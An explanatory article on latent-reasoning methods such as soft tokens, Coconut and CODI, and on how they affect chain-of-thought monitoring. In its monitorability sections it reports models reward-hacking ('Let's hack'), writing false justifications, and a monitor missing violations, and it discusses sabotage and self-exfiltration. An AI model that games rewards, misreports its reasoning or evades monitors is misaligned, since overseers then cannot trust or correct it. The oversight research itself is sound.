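# Soft tokens and hidden states as mediums for model reasoning, and what each means for oversight

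## How a language model carries its reasoning from one step to the next

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given a hard question, current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. The model takes each token of that reasoning as input when it produces the next one, so the chain of thought is part of the computation as well as text a person can read.

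Since about 2024, researchers have also built models that feed back something other than a written token. Some feed back a soft token, a weighted average of the vectors for several tokens. Others feed back a hidden state, the vector of internal activations that the model would otherwise use to pick its next token. Either change affects oversight, because much of the current checking of AI agents is done by a person or a second model reading the chain of thought.

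### One step of the loop

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. A transformer stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes an example model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 28 layers.

A step begins when the latest token's embedding enters the first layer. Each layer does two things to the vector at that position: attention adds information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small network transforms the result. What comes out of the last layer is the hidden state, h. (Every layer produces a hidden state of its own; without a qualifier the term means the last one.)

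The output layer multiplies h by a large matrix to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "so", "but" and "wait", with scores of 2, 1 and 0.1, their probabilities would be 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "but", the embedding of "but" becomes the input at the next position, and the process repeats.

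The next step receives the same vector for "but" whether that word had a probability of 0.24 or 0.99, so the input omits how likely the word was. *CoTS* (2026), which proposes a softer form of sampling, objects that sampling keeps the text readable but immediately discards the other candidates.

Drawing each token at random also limits what training can change, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) of Redwood Research describe in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Training adjusts a network by sending derivatives backward through the computation, and derivatives can't pass through a random draw. So training can make a useful token more likely, but it can't slightly adjust the token itself to suit the next step. The researchers consider training through the representation fed back into the model an especially likely way for reasoning to become hard to monitor.

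### Why long reasoning has to come back through the input

Within one forward pass (one trip through the layers), information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 12 can use what layer 11 produced at the same position and at every earlier position. What layer 20 produced can reach layer 3 only at a later position, and only by influencing which token the software draws, because that token is fed back into the bottom layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this with a diagram in which a path that avoids the written tokens can go "up" or "right" but never down.

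Going right is not free either. Every time attention carries something from an earlier position to a later one, it also carries it up a layer. In a 28-layer model, then, no chain of dependent steps can run through more than 28 layers without meeting a token, however long the prompt. A model that writes 100 tokens can string together as many as 2,800 layers, but a single word sits between each stretch of 28 and the next. (Opaque serial depth is the name for the length of the longest stretch with no readable step in it.)

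The limit applies to serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer can still do an enormous amount of work in parallel. Complexity theory gives some reason to think the limit matters. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, including some kinds of planning. But those results apply as inputs grow without bound, so we can't use them to tell which tasks a particular model of fixed depth will fail at.

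A transformer also carries information forward outside the text. At every layer it stores two vectors for each past position, a key and a value, and later positions attend to them. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this key-value cache as a pair of matrices per layer that lengthen with the text. It calls the cache the "hidden state", but in work on feeding back hidden states that term usually means the vector h. A model could compute at token 10 that a file looks like a trap, store that in its activations, and act on it at token 400 without writing anything about it in between. It could not build on the thought this way indefinitely, because each time a later position uses it, the result sits at least one layer higher, and the model has a finite number of layers.

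Information about the low-probability candidates from the earlier example may survive in the same way. The input "but" contains no information about "so", yet the activations that led to both are still in the cache. Sampling limits only the information that returns to the first layer.

### Three things a model can send back

A designer has three obvious candidates for the input to the next pass. In the table, E(v) is the embedding of token v and p(v) is its softmax probability.

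| Medium | Next input | What a log of the step would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hard token | E(y), where y is the one token drawn | One token |
| Soft token | The sum of p(v)·E(v) over the candidates | A list of tokens with weights |
| Hidden state | h | A long list of numbers with no labels |

For the three-word example, the soft token is 0.66·E("so") + 0.24·E("but") + 0.10·E("wait"). Implementations commonly keep only the top few candidates and rescale their weights to add up to one, as in the formula that *CoTS* gives for earlier methods. The best-known method that uses the hidden state h is Coconut (Hao et al., 2024). *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) expresses it as one equation, where the input at each latent step is the hidden state from the previous step.

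The term "latent reasoning" often covers both soft tokens and hidden states, and "soft tokens" is sometimes used as broadly. *TARPO* (2026), a method that switches between written and unwritten steps, calls a weighted sum of embeddings a latent unit, while *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) lists Coconut's hidden states under "soft tokens". Other papers separate the two. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) uses "latent reasoning" only for feeding the previous latent state back into the model, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) puts soft thinking in a separate category on the grounds that it brings none of the large efficiency gains of latent reasoning.

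Despite their shared label, soft tokens and returned hidden states come from different points in the model. A soft token is computed after the output layer, so it keeps only how strongly each vocabulary item scored, and an overseer who logs the weights can inspect a list of real words. A returned hidden state skips the output layer, so its contents need not correspond to vocabulary items. *RuPLaR* (2026) criticizes Coconut because hidden states and token embeddings occupy different spaces, so the first layer receives a kind of vector it was not originally trained on, whereas soft tokens at least stay in the embedding space.

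Listing the words in a blend does not establish what the blend means, though. Sheffield and colleagues do not count either soft tokens or hidden states as readable steps. They object to blends because a sum of embeddings has no clear counterpart in language and is an input the model never received in pretraining. That seems right as a warning against taking the weights at face value. But it does not make logs of soft tokens and hidden states equally uninformative, and experiments are needed to determine how much the weights reveal.

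Some designs also fall between soft tokens and hidden states. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) replaces the output layer during reasoning with a small projector that mixes 12,000 to 24,000 learned vectors instead of the roughly 150,000 in the vocabulary. The result has the form of a soft token, but the vectors in the mix don't correspond to tokens a person could read. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* fuses the hidden state with the vocabulary's predictions. Whatever a new design is called, it is useful for an overseer to know whether everything fed back into the model has to go through the vocabulary.

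### The case for reading chains of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard argument that written reasoning is useful for safety. It is a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, and it gives two reasons why a monitor might learn something from the text.

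If long serial reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought, then on a hard enough task the model must use the text as working memory, so the text contains the information the model relies on. That information could still be illegible, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. The paper therefore also relies on an empirical premise that pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do.

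The other is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their reasoning down even when they could manage without it. Researchers have caught models exploiting flaws in their training tasks after writing things like "Let's hack". It helps that developers of reasoning models have mostly based rewards on the final answer and not the chain of thought, which can therefore contain things that training would penalize in an answer.

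Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the track record comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The two would fail for different reasons. Propensity can weaken if a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning, or if training penalizes long reasoning. Necessity weakens when models can do more inside a single pass, or when the architecture provides another route to the early layers, as soft tokens and returned hidden states do. Even where necessity holds, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so the incriminating part might stay in the activations while the text looks harmless. The necessity argument also covers only harms that require hard thinking. They expect sabotage and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights out) to qualify, but leave the general question open.

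Both supports have weakened since. In March 2026 OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was more pessimistic. The study tracks two proxies: how well models reason without a chain of thought, which bears on necessity, and how well they can control what they write, which bears on propensity. Better base models and some architectural changes raise the first, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can raise the second. The researchers call the proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from its own pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.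 How much architecture contributes is disputed, most visibly in the case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denies that the model's recurrent depth (running layers repeatedly before each token) caused the decline.

### Monitorable and faithful are different claims

Monitorability is how easily a monitor can detect things about a model, such as an intention to cheat. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down that intention is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning accurately describes the computation behind the answer. Nobody can observe that computation directly, so researchers test faithfulness through behavior. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests it by showing a predictor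 the model's reasoning on one question and asking it to forecast the model's answer to a slightly altered one. The paper tests monitorability by making a change that shifts the model's answer, then checking whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect the change's influence.

A chain of thought can pass a test of faithfulness but fail one of monitorability, or the reverse. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of both kinds in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In one study, models analyzed code for security holes. The researchers found a direction in one model's activations that tracked whether it had identified a vulnerability. Suppressing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11, so the stated step had some causal connection to the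 answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference solution, graded that model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time. Always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. The jury unanimously accepted one analysis describing a buffer overflow that could not happen.

In their other study, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint from a supposed authority had changed the model's answer, but seven different analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Neither study is strong on its own. The effect on verdicts in the first was borderline (p = 0.051). In the second, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning text may have added nothing. Together, they still show that a good result on one property does not guarantee a good result on the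 other.

Written reasoning is itself an imperfect standard for judging soft tokens and hidden states. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. After the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Omitting a hint is less serious than writing a false justification, and may not always be a fault. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named, and that for some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint were rated faithful by other measures.

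In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, Korbak argues that researchers overstate unfaithfulness because they test tasks where the model doesn't need the chain of thought. That criticism seems to apply to quiz questions with hints. Exame reports a more recent result that is harder to dismiss because it comes from a simulated security exercise. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as monitor, missed 19% of the logs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of logs or explain the result. AISI points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots, so the problem may be more with the monitor than with the chain of thought. In other tests, reading the chain of thought revealed problems that a monitor watching only the actions had missed.

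## How soft tokens are built

In symbols, a soft token is this weighted average of embeddings:

s = Σ pᵢeᵢ

Here pᵢ is the softmax probability of token i, and eᵢ is its embedding.

### A vocabulary of four words

Suppose the vocabulary has four words and each embedding has only two numbers, so that the words sit at the corners of a square.

| Word | Embedding | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| add | (1, 1) | 0.6 |
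| subtract | (−1, −1) | 0.3 |
| stop | (1, −1) | 0.1 |
| repeat | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The soft token's first number is 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and its second is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so s = (0.4, 0.2). Hard sampling would return one corner of the square, most often (1, 1).

The soft token always stays within the square, because probabilities are never negative and always add up to one. The region these weighted averages can reach is called the convex hull of the points. In a real model, the hull of the word embeddings has thousands of dimensions, but every soft token still lies within it, while a hidden state fed back into the model can lie anywhere.

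Although a soft token lies among the words, its position doesn't always show which words were blended. Equal blends of "add" and "subtract" and of "stop" and "repeat" both land on (0, 0). The point (0.4, 0.2) is also ambiguous, since weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 produce it too. Real vocabularies have the same problem because they contain far more tokens than an embedding has numbers. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SofT-GRPO* that this makes the embeddings linearly dependent (some are combinations of others). An overseer who wants to know what went into a blend should therefore log the weights when the software computes them, rather than rely on recovering them from the vector.

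Averaging can also shorten the vector. The blend (0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45, while each word's vector has a length of 1.41. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) raises this issue for models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. But a transformer rescales its input before each sublayer, so direction matters more than length. The blend is still closest in direction to "add", at 18 degrees away.

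### Temperature and truncation

Developers usually adjust the distribution before blending, with the same controls they use for ordinary sampling. Temperature divides the model's scores before softmax, which is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.6, the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04, and the soft token moves to (0.54, 0.46). At 0.2 it reaches (0.94, 0.94). As the temperature nears zero, the soft token approaches the embedding of "add", which is a hard token. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) uses this limit for what it calls fuzzy tokens, which are ordinary token embeddings with random noise added.

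The candidates are usually truncated, which means keeping only the most probable tokens and rescaling their weights. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) includes truncation in its definition of a soft token. In the example, keeping the top two words gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a blend of (0.33, 0.33), which lies on the line between "add" and "subtract". Keeping only the top word gives a hard token.

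Truncation also reduces computation. In the 28-layer example model from earlier, blending 15 tokens takes about 31,000 multiplications, compared with 311 million for the whole vocabulary.

Both of these limits lead to the most probable token, so they reproduce greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its top choice. Reproducing ordinary sampling, which sometimes picks "subtract", requires a random draw. *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws K tokens at random and combines their embeddings. With K = 1 the result is an ordinary sampled token, and as K grows it approaches the full soft token. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) allows either taking the k most probable tokens or drawing k different ones at random.

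### Soft Thinking

The best-known method built on the formula comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*. It changes only the reasoning phase:

1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token. Zhang and colleagues call this whole distribution a "concept token".
2. The software applies top-k and top-p (30 and 0.95 in their experiments), keeps the n most probable tokens and rescales their weights. The best n was 15 for one model and 10 for the other two.
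3. It blends the embeddings with those weights and feeds the blend in as the next input.
4. It computes the entropy of the distribution, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability.
5. If the entropy stays below a threshold for enough steps in a row, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning. The phase also ends if that marker becomes the most probable token. The model then writes its answer in ordinary sampled tokens.

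The stopping rule in step 5 is called Cold Stop. Zhang and colleagues tried entropy thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and required between 128 and 1,024 consecutive steps below the threshold. The four-word distribution has an entropy of 0.90, while a blend of 98% one word and 2% another has an entropy of about 0.1. The rule therefore takes effect only after a long stretch in which nearly every token was almost certain, as happens when a model repeats itself.

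Soft Thinking needs no training because it reuses the model's own embedding table and adds no parameters. The vocabulary connects the network's output to its input, and the method fails without that connection. When Zhang and colleagues fed hidden states straight back into QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, it solved no problems on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2024 or the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and every run hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

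The convex hull can't be the whole explanation. An unweighted average of the top five embeddings also lies in the hull, but with that as input the model scored 6.66% on AIME and 7.49% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.33% and 62.72% for Soft Thinking. The input also seems to need to be close to a single word's embedding, and most soft tokens are. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured an average entropy of 0.18 for the blending weights in QwQ-32B. Replacing a soft token with its top word barely changed the internal activations (cosine similarity averaged 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). This similarity to ordinary tokens is part of the reason a model can handle soft tokens without being trained on them.

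Zhang and colleagues also justify Soft Thinking theoretically, as an approximation to the ideal of averaging the model's answer over every possible chain of thought. Soft Thinking instead computes one answer from averaged words, which gives the same result only if the output changes linearly with the input. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, tested a simple case by asking for the color of a blend, such as half "blood" and a quarter each of "grass" and "sky". A linear response would be 50% red, 25% green and 25% blue. Across six sets of words and ten phrasings, the largest component's color got 99.5%. The linear approximation therefore looks poor when no single word makes up nearly all of the blend.

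### How well Soft Thinking performs

Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on four math and science benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond) and three coding benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench). The table shows average accuracy for ordinary sampled reasoning and for Soft Thinking, and the change in length.

| Model | Math and science accuracy | Length | Coding accuracy | Length |
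|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84% → 86.32% | −11.6% | 85.70% → 86.18% | −16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.32% → 83.03% | −22.4% | 83.23% → 84.13% | −19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.31% → 82.42% | −17.9% | 83.14% → 83.84% | −16.3% |

These gains are small. The largest for QwQ-32B, 6.45 points on AIME 2024, amounts to about two problems out of thirty. The comparison also favors Soft Thinking. The scores come from the best-performing combinations of stopping threshold and run length, and the lengths count only correct answers, which leaves out failed runs that kept repeating until the limit.

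Some of the method's gains also depend on Cold Stop, its stopping rule. With soft tokens but no Cold Stop, QwQ-32B scored 73.33% on AIME and 56.98% on LiveCodeBench, below the 76.88% and 62.00% it scored with ordinary text. Adding Cold Stop raised both scores above those for ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run of ordinary text with the same stopping rule, which would have been a useful control.

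A larger replication was less favorable. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners*, ran the original Soft Thinking code on three models and eight benchmarks, averaging 32 runs on the small competition sets. These are the average scores:

| Model | Text, sampled | Text, greedy | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50% | 71.57% | 71.50% | 79.55% |
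| QwQ-32B | 82.35% | 82.64% | 80.06% | 83.63% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99% | 76.85% | 79.21% | 84.62% |

Plain Soft Thinking performed worse than sampled text on all three. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the top word dominating each blend, which makes the model follow roughly the path it would take under greedy decoding. Consistent with this, the sequence of top words overlapped with greedy text more than sampled text did.

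The two papers may conflict less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues don't list an entropy threshold among their main settings, and their QwQ-32B scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench (76.67% and 57.71%) are close to what Zhang and colleagues got without Cold Stop. If leaving out Cold Stop explains the difference, both results are right, and Soft Thinking's advantage depends on a well-tuned rule for when to stop.

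The last column shows a fix from Wu and colleagues, who add random Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability and then apply softmax with a temperature of 0.5. In the four-word example, noise of −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on the first three words would change their weights to 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02, giving "subtract" the largest weight on this step. As the softmax temperature approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary sampling, which picks each word with its original probability. The noise restores the variety that plain soft tokens lack, which reinforcement learning also needs.

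Tang and colleagues tested the noisy version on smaller models. It beat ordinary text on all six mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model gained between 3.1 and 5.5 points, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained at most 2. But they capped responses at 4,096 tokens, while the 32-billion-parameter models above used roughly 9,000 to 12,000 tokens on a correct AIME answer. Some of the improvement could come from more answers finishing within the cap.

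### Mixture of Inputs

Another way to keep the randomness is to sample a token as usual and blend it with the distribution it came from. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, call this Mixture of Inputs. They treat the distribution as a prior belief and the sampled token as evidence, which leads to these weights:

wᵢ = [H·pᵢ + (β + 1 − H)·yᵢ] / (β + 1)

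Here yᵢ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. H is the entropy divided by its maximum value, so it runs from 0 to 1, and β is a setting whose larger values give the sampled token more weight. When H is 0, the input is just the sampled token. The weights equal the original distribution only if H is 1 and β is 0.

Suppose the model in the four-word example samples "subtract". H is 0.65, and with β = 1 the weights become 0.19 for "add", 0.77 for "subtract" and 0.03 for "stop". The resulting input is (−0.55, −0.61), near the corner for "subtract". With Soft Thinking, the input would be (0.4, 0.2) whichever word was sampled.

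In a real vocabulary, the blend is much closer to a hard token than this. Maximum entropy for 151,936 tokens is about 11.9, so a distribution with the same entropy of 0.90 has an H of only 0.075. The formula then gives the sampled token at least 96% of the weight, and the alternatives share the rest. Mixture of Inputs is therefore close to ordinary sampling, and it leaves an ordinary transcript because the sampled tokens are still the output.

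Zhuang and colleagues tested their method on four models, using AIME, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and an arithmetic puzzle called Count Down 4. Each model's average accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.4 points. Accuracy improved in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark and fell slightly in the other. On AIME and the puzzle, they reported the best configuration for each method, and their method had six times as many to choose from as ordinary sampling because of its extra setting, β. On the other two benchmarks, where they fixed the settings in advance, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

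Their experiment also included plain soft tokens as a baseline. Three of the four models got worse, with QwQ-32B falling from 72.86% to 60.96% on average, while Gemma-3-27B improved slightly. Coding scores fell most, with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B dropping from 39.92% to 16.04% on LiveCodeBench. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the losses to leaving the sampled token out of the model's next input. If the software writes "subtract" but the next step receives a blend dominated by "add", the model continues from an input that doesn't match the written text. That would plausibly be worse for code, where a single wrong token can break a program.

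### Why long runs can degrade

A single blend does little harm, even though pretraining included none. But the model's output from it determines the next blend, and the activations it leaves in the cache influence every later step, so the distortion carries forward. Hard sampling returns the input to a familiar vector at each step, even if it picks the wrong token.

Zhang and colleagues saw the result in runs without Cold Stop, where the model would start to repeat itself and continue to the length limit. *SwiReasoning* (2025) describes a similar drift into noise and deals with it by alternating between soft reasoning and ordinary text. The model switches to ordinary text when entropy falls below a reference value set at the start of the current block, and returns to soft reasoning when entropy rises above it.

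Repeated feedback would distort a blend even if the transformer handled mixtures perfectly. Backour shows this for a blend of two words. Let u be the weight of the first word minus the weight of the second, so that u = 0 is an equal blend and u = 1 is the first word alone. If neither word has an overall advantage, each step changes u as follows:

u(next) = tanh(L·u / 2)

L measures how differently the two words would lead the model to continue. When L is above 2, feedback magnifies any imbalance between them. With L = 4, a 60/40 blend becomes 69/31, then 82/18, 93/7 and 97/3. Below 2, every blend moves toward 50/50. With L = 1, a 60/40 blend and a 40/60 blend are nearly the same after a few steps, so the information about which word was ahead is lost.

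Changing the temperature doesn't easily solve the problem, because applying a temperature to the feedback divides L by that temperature. Backour measured L in 50-step runs of Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it and found it mostly above 2, where one word takes over. Raising the temperature enough to prevent this pushed the blends into the range where they wash out, and the change came at about the predicted value.

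The repetition therefore has two possible explanations, each with a different fix. If unfamiliar inputs cause it, the model needs training on soft tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest this fix because they say Cold Stop limits the damage without removing the cause. If the repetition occurs because one word keeps dominating the blend, soft reasoning inherits greedy decoding's known tendency to repeat text, and noise should help. The results with Gumbel noise favor the second explanation for much of the lost accuracy, because noisy blends are just as unfamiliar to the model and still outperform sampled text. The results don't rule out the first explanation for very long runs.

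## How hidden states replace written reasoning

A soft token passes through the vocabulary on its way back to the first layer. Hidden-state feedback skips that stage. If h(k) is the last layer's hidden state at step k, and x(k+1) is the input to the next step, the rule is:

x(k+1) = h(k)

| | Soft token | Hidden-state feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Produces h(k) | Produces h(k) |
| Output layer | Scores every token in the vocabulary | Skipped |
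| Softmax | Turns the scores into weights pᵢ | Skipped |
| Next input | Σ pᵢeᵢ | h(k) |
| Where the input can lie | Inside the convex hull of the embeddings | Anywhere |

Some designs pass the hidden state through a small learned network before using it as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) covers designs with and without this network in the formula x(k+1) = g(h(k)), where g either leaves the vector unchanged or is a learned projection.

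In the four-word example, the embeddings are the corners of a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each dimension. Suppose the last layer produces (3, −2), which is outside the square, so no blend of the four embeddings can equal it. If the output layer uses the same vectors as the embedding table, the scores are 5 for "stop", 1 for "add", −1 for "subtract" and −5 for "repeat". Softmax then gives "stop" 98% of the weight, and the soft token is about (1.00, −0.96), close to the embedding of "stop". With hidden-state feedback, the next step receives (3, −2) itself.

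The two inputs differ in direction as well as length. The state (3, −2) points about 11 degrees away from "stop", and the soft token points less than 1 degree away.

Because its inputs can stray this far from any word, the method needs training, as QwQ-32B's failure with untrained feedback showed. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. When a model uses the same table for input and output (tied embeddings), choosing the top word and feeding in its embedding is roughly like moving the hidden state to the nearest word. Skipping that move does little harm if the state was already close to a word. When the two tables are separate, the hidden state is less likely to resemble the inputs the model was trained on.

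### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Researchers at Meta built it on GPT-2, a 2019 model with roughly 100 million parameters.

Coconut switches between a text mode and a vector mode. A start marker right after the question begins vector mode, in which each input is the hidden state from the previous position. An end marker switches the inputs back to token embeddings, and the model writes its answer as ordinary text. Hao and colleagues tried training a small classifier to determine when to end vector mode, and they tried always running the same number of steps. Both methods worked about equally well, so the researchers mostly used a fixed number.

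The training starts with written solutions and removes them a line at a time. One problem from the data says that John cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4 inches, that it grows half an inch a month, and that each cut costs $100. It asks what he pays per year. With two vectors per written step, the setting for arithmetic, training goes through these stages:

| Stage | Vectors after the question | Text the model must still write |
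|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300, answer |
| 1 | 2 | 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300, answer |
| 2 | 4 | 12/4=3, 100×3=300, answer |
| 3 | 6 | 100×3=300, answer |
| 4 | 6 | Answer |

The loss is computed only on the remaining text. It doesn't specify what the vectors should contain, and Hao and colleagues stress that it doesn't train them to summarize the deleted lines. A vector is useful if it makes the later text easier to predict. Gradients from that text flow back through every vector, which is the kind of training that Sheffield and colleagues warned about.

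Training a model to reason in hidden states is also slow, because the model can't compute each vector until it has computed the one before it. Training with n vectors therefore takes n + 1 passes in sequence. With written solutions, the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer can process every position in a single pass.

### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles with invented words. In ProntoQA, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from a list of rules. In ProsQA, which the team created, it has to answer questions like "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" by finding a chain of rules from Tom to the right category, among rules that lead elsewhere. The average ProsQA puzzle has 23 names and categories, 36 links between them, and a shortest path of about four steps.

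| Training method (GPT-2) | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged training with no vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Staged training with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

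Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA and one point on ProntoQA, but less accurate by 9 points on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. It was faster on all three, taking 0.09 seconds per arithmetic problem compared with 0.26 for written reasoning.

The ProsQA result became the best-known argument for reasoning in hidden states, but the last two rows weaken it. A pause token is a fixed learned marker that adds computation without feeding back anything from the previous step. Replacing the vectors with pause tokens lowered accuracy on ProsQA by 0.4 points, and removing the vectors without replacing them lowered it by 1.5. So nearly all of the advantage came from the staged training. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck in the logic tasks. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*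 supports this reading with a later replication, in which Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA barely changed when the researchers cut the number of vectors to zero at test time.

Results on GSM8K are better evidence that the vectors contribute to the model's answers. Coconut scored 10 points higher than a model trained the same way with pause tokens in place of the vectors. Using one vector per written step improved accuracy, and using two improved it further. But using three lowered accuracy slightly and made results less consistent, because the loss spiked when training moved to a new stage.

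Hao and colleagues also argue that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once. They ended vector mode early and measured which category the model would name next. In a puzzle about someone called Alex, the leading candidate after one vector was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two vectors, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87, so the model had evidently not committed to "lempus". Hao and colleagues compare the process to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. The replication found that a vector can encode several candidates, but that the model drops some paths before exploring them properly. Since pause tokens did about as well on these puzzles, a search from vector to vector can't be necessary for the high score.

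### CODI

In staged training, whatever the model forgets or fails to learn at one stage carries over to the next. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stages with a single round of self-distillation, in which one model uses the same weights to act as both teacher and student on each training problem. As teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As student, it receives only the question, produces six vectors by feeding its hidden states back in as input, and then writes the answer. A small two-layer network transforms each hidden state before it returns to the input.

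The training loss has three parts:

L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(match)

- L(teacher) is the usual next-token loss on the written reasoning and the answer.
- L(student) is the same loss on the answer alone, after the vectors.
- L(match) measures how far apart the two runs' activations are at one position, the colon in "The answer is:".

For the third term, Shen and colleagues take the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's activations and average over the layers. If the teacher had (2, 0) at some layer and the student had (1.5, 1), the distance would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. They scale each layer's distance by the spread of the teacher's activations, because activations differ greatly in magnitude between layers. They treat the teacher's values as fixed, so this term pulls the student toward the teacher and not the reverse.

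Shen and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's activations at the colon because it comes immediately before the answer. By then, attention in the teacher's run has gathered information from the written steps. The student has no written steps, so it can produce similar activations only if its vectors supply equivalent information. Shen and colleagues support this choice with a derivation in which written reasoning adds a separate term to the activations at the colon. The derivation leaves out the softmax inside attention, so it motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

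They also delete the last reasoning step from the teacher's text. In the grass problem, the teacher could otherwise copy "300" from that step, and its activations at the colon would contain little of the earlier reasoning. Keeping the step reduced GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%.

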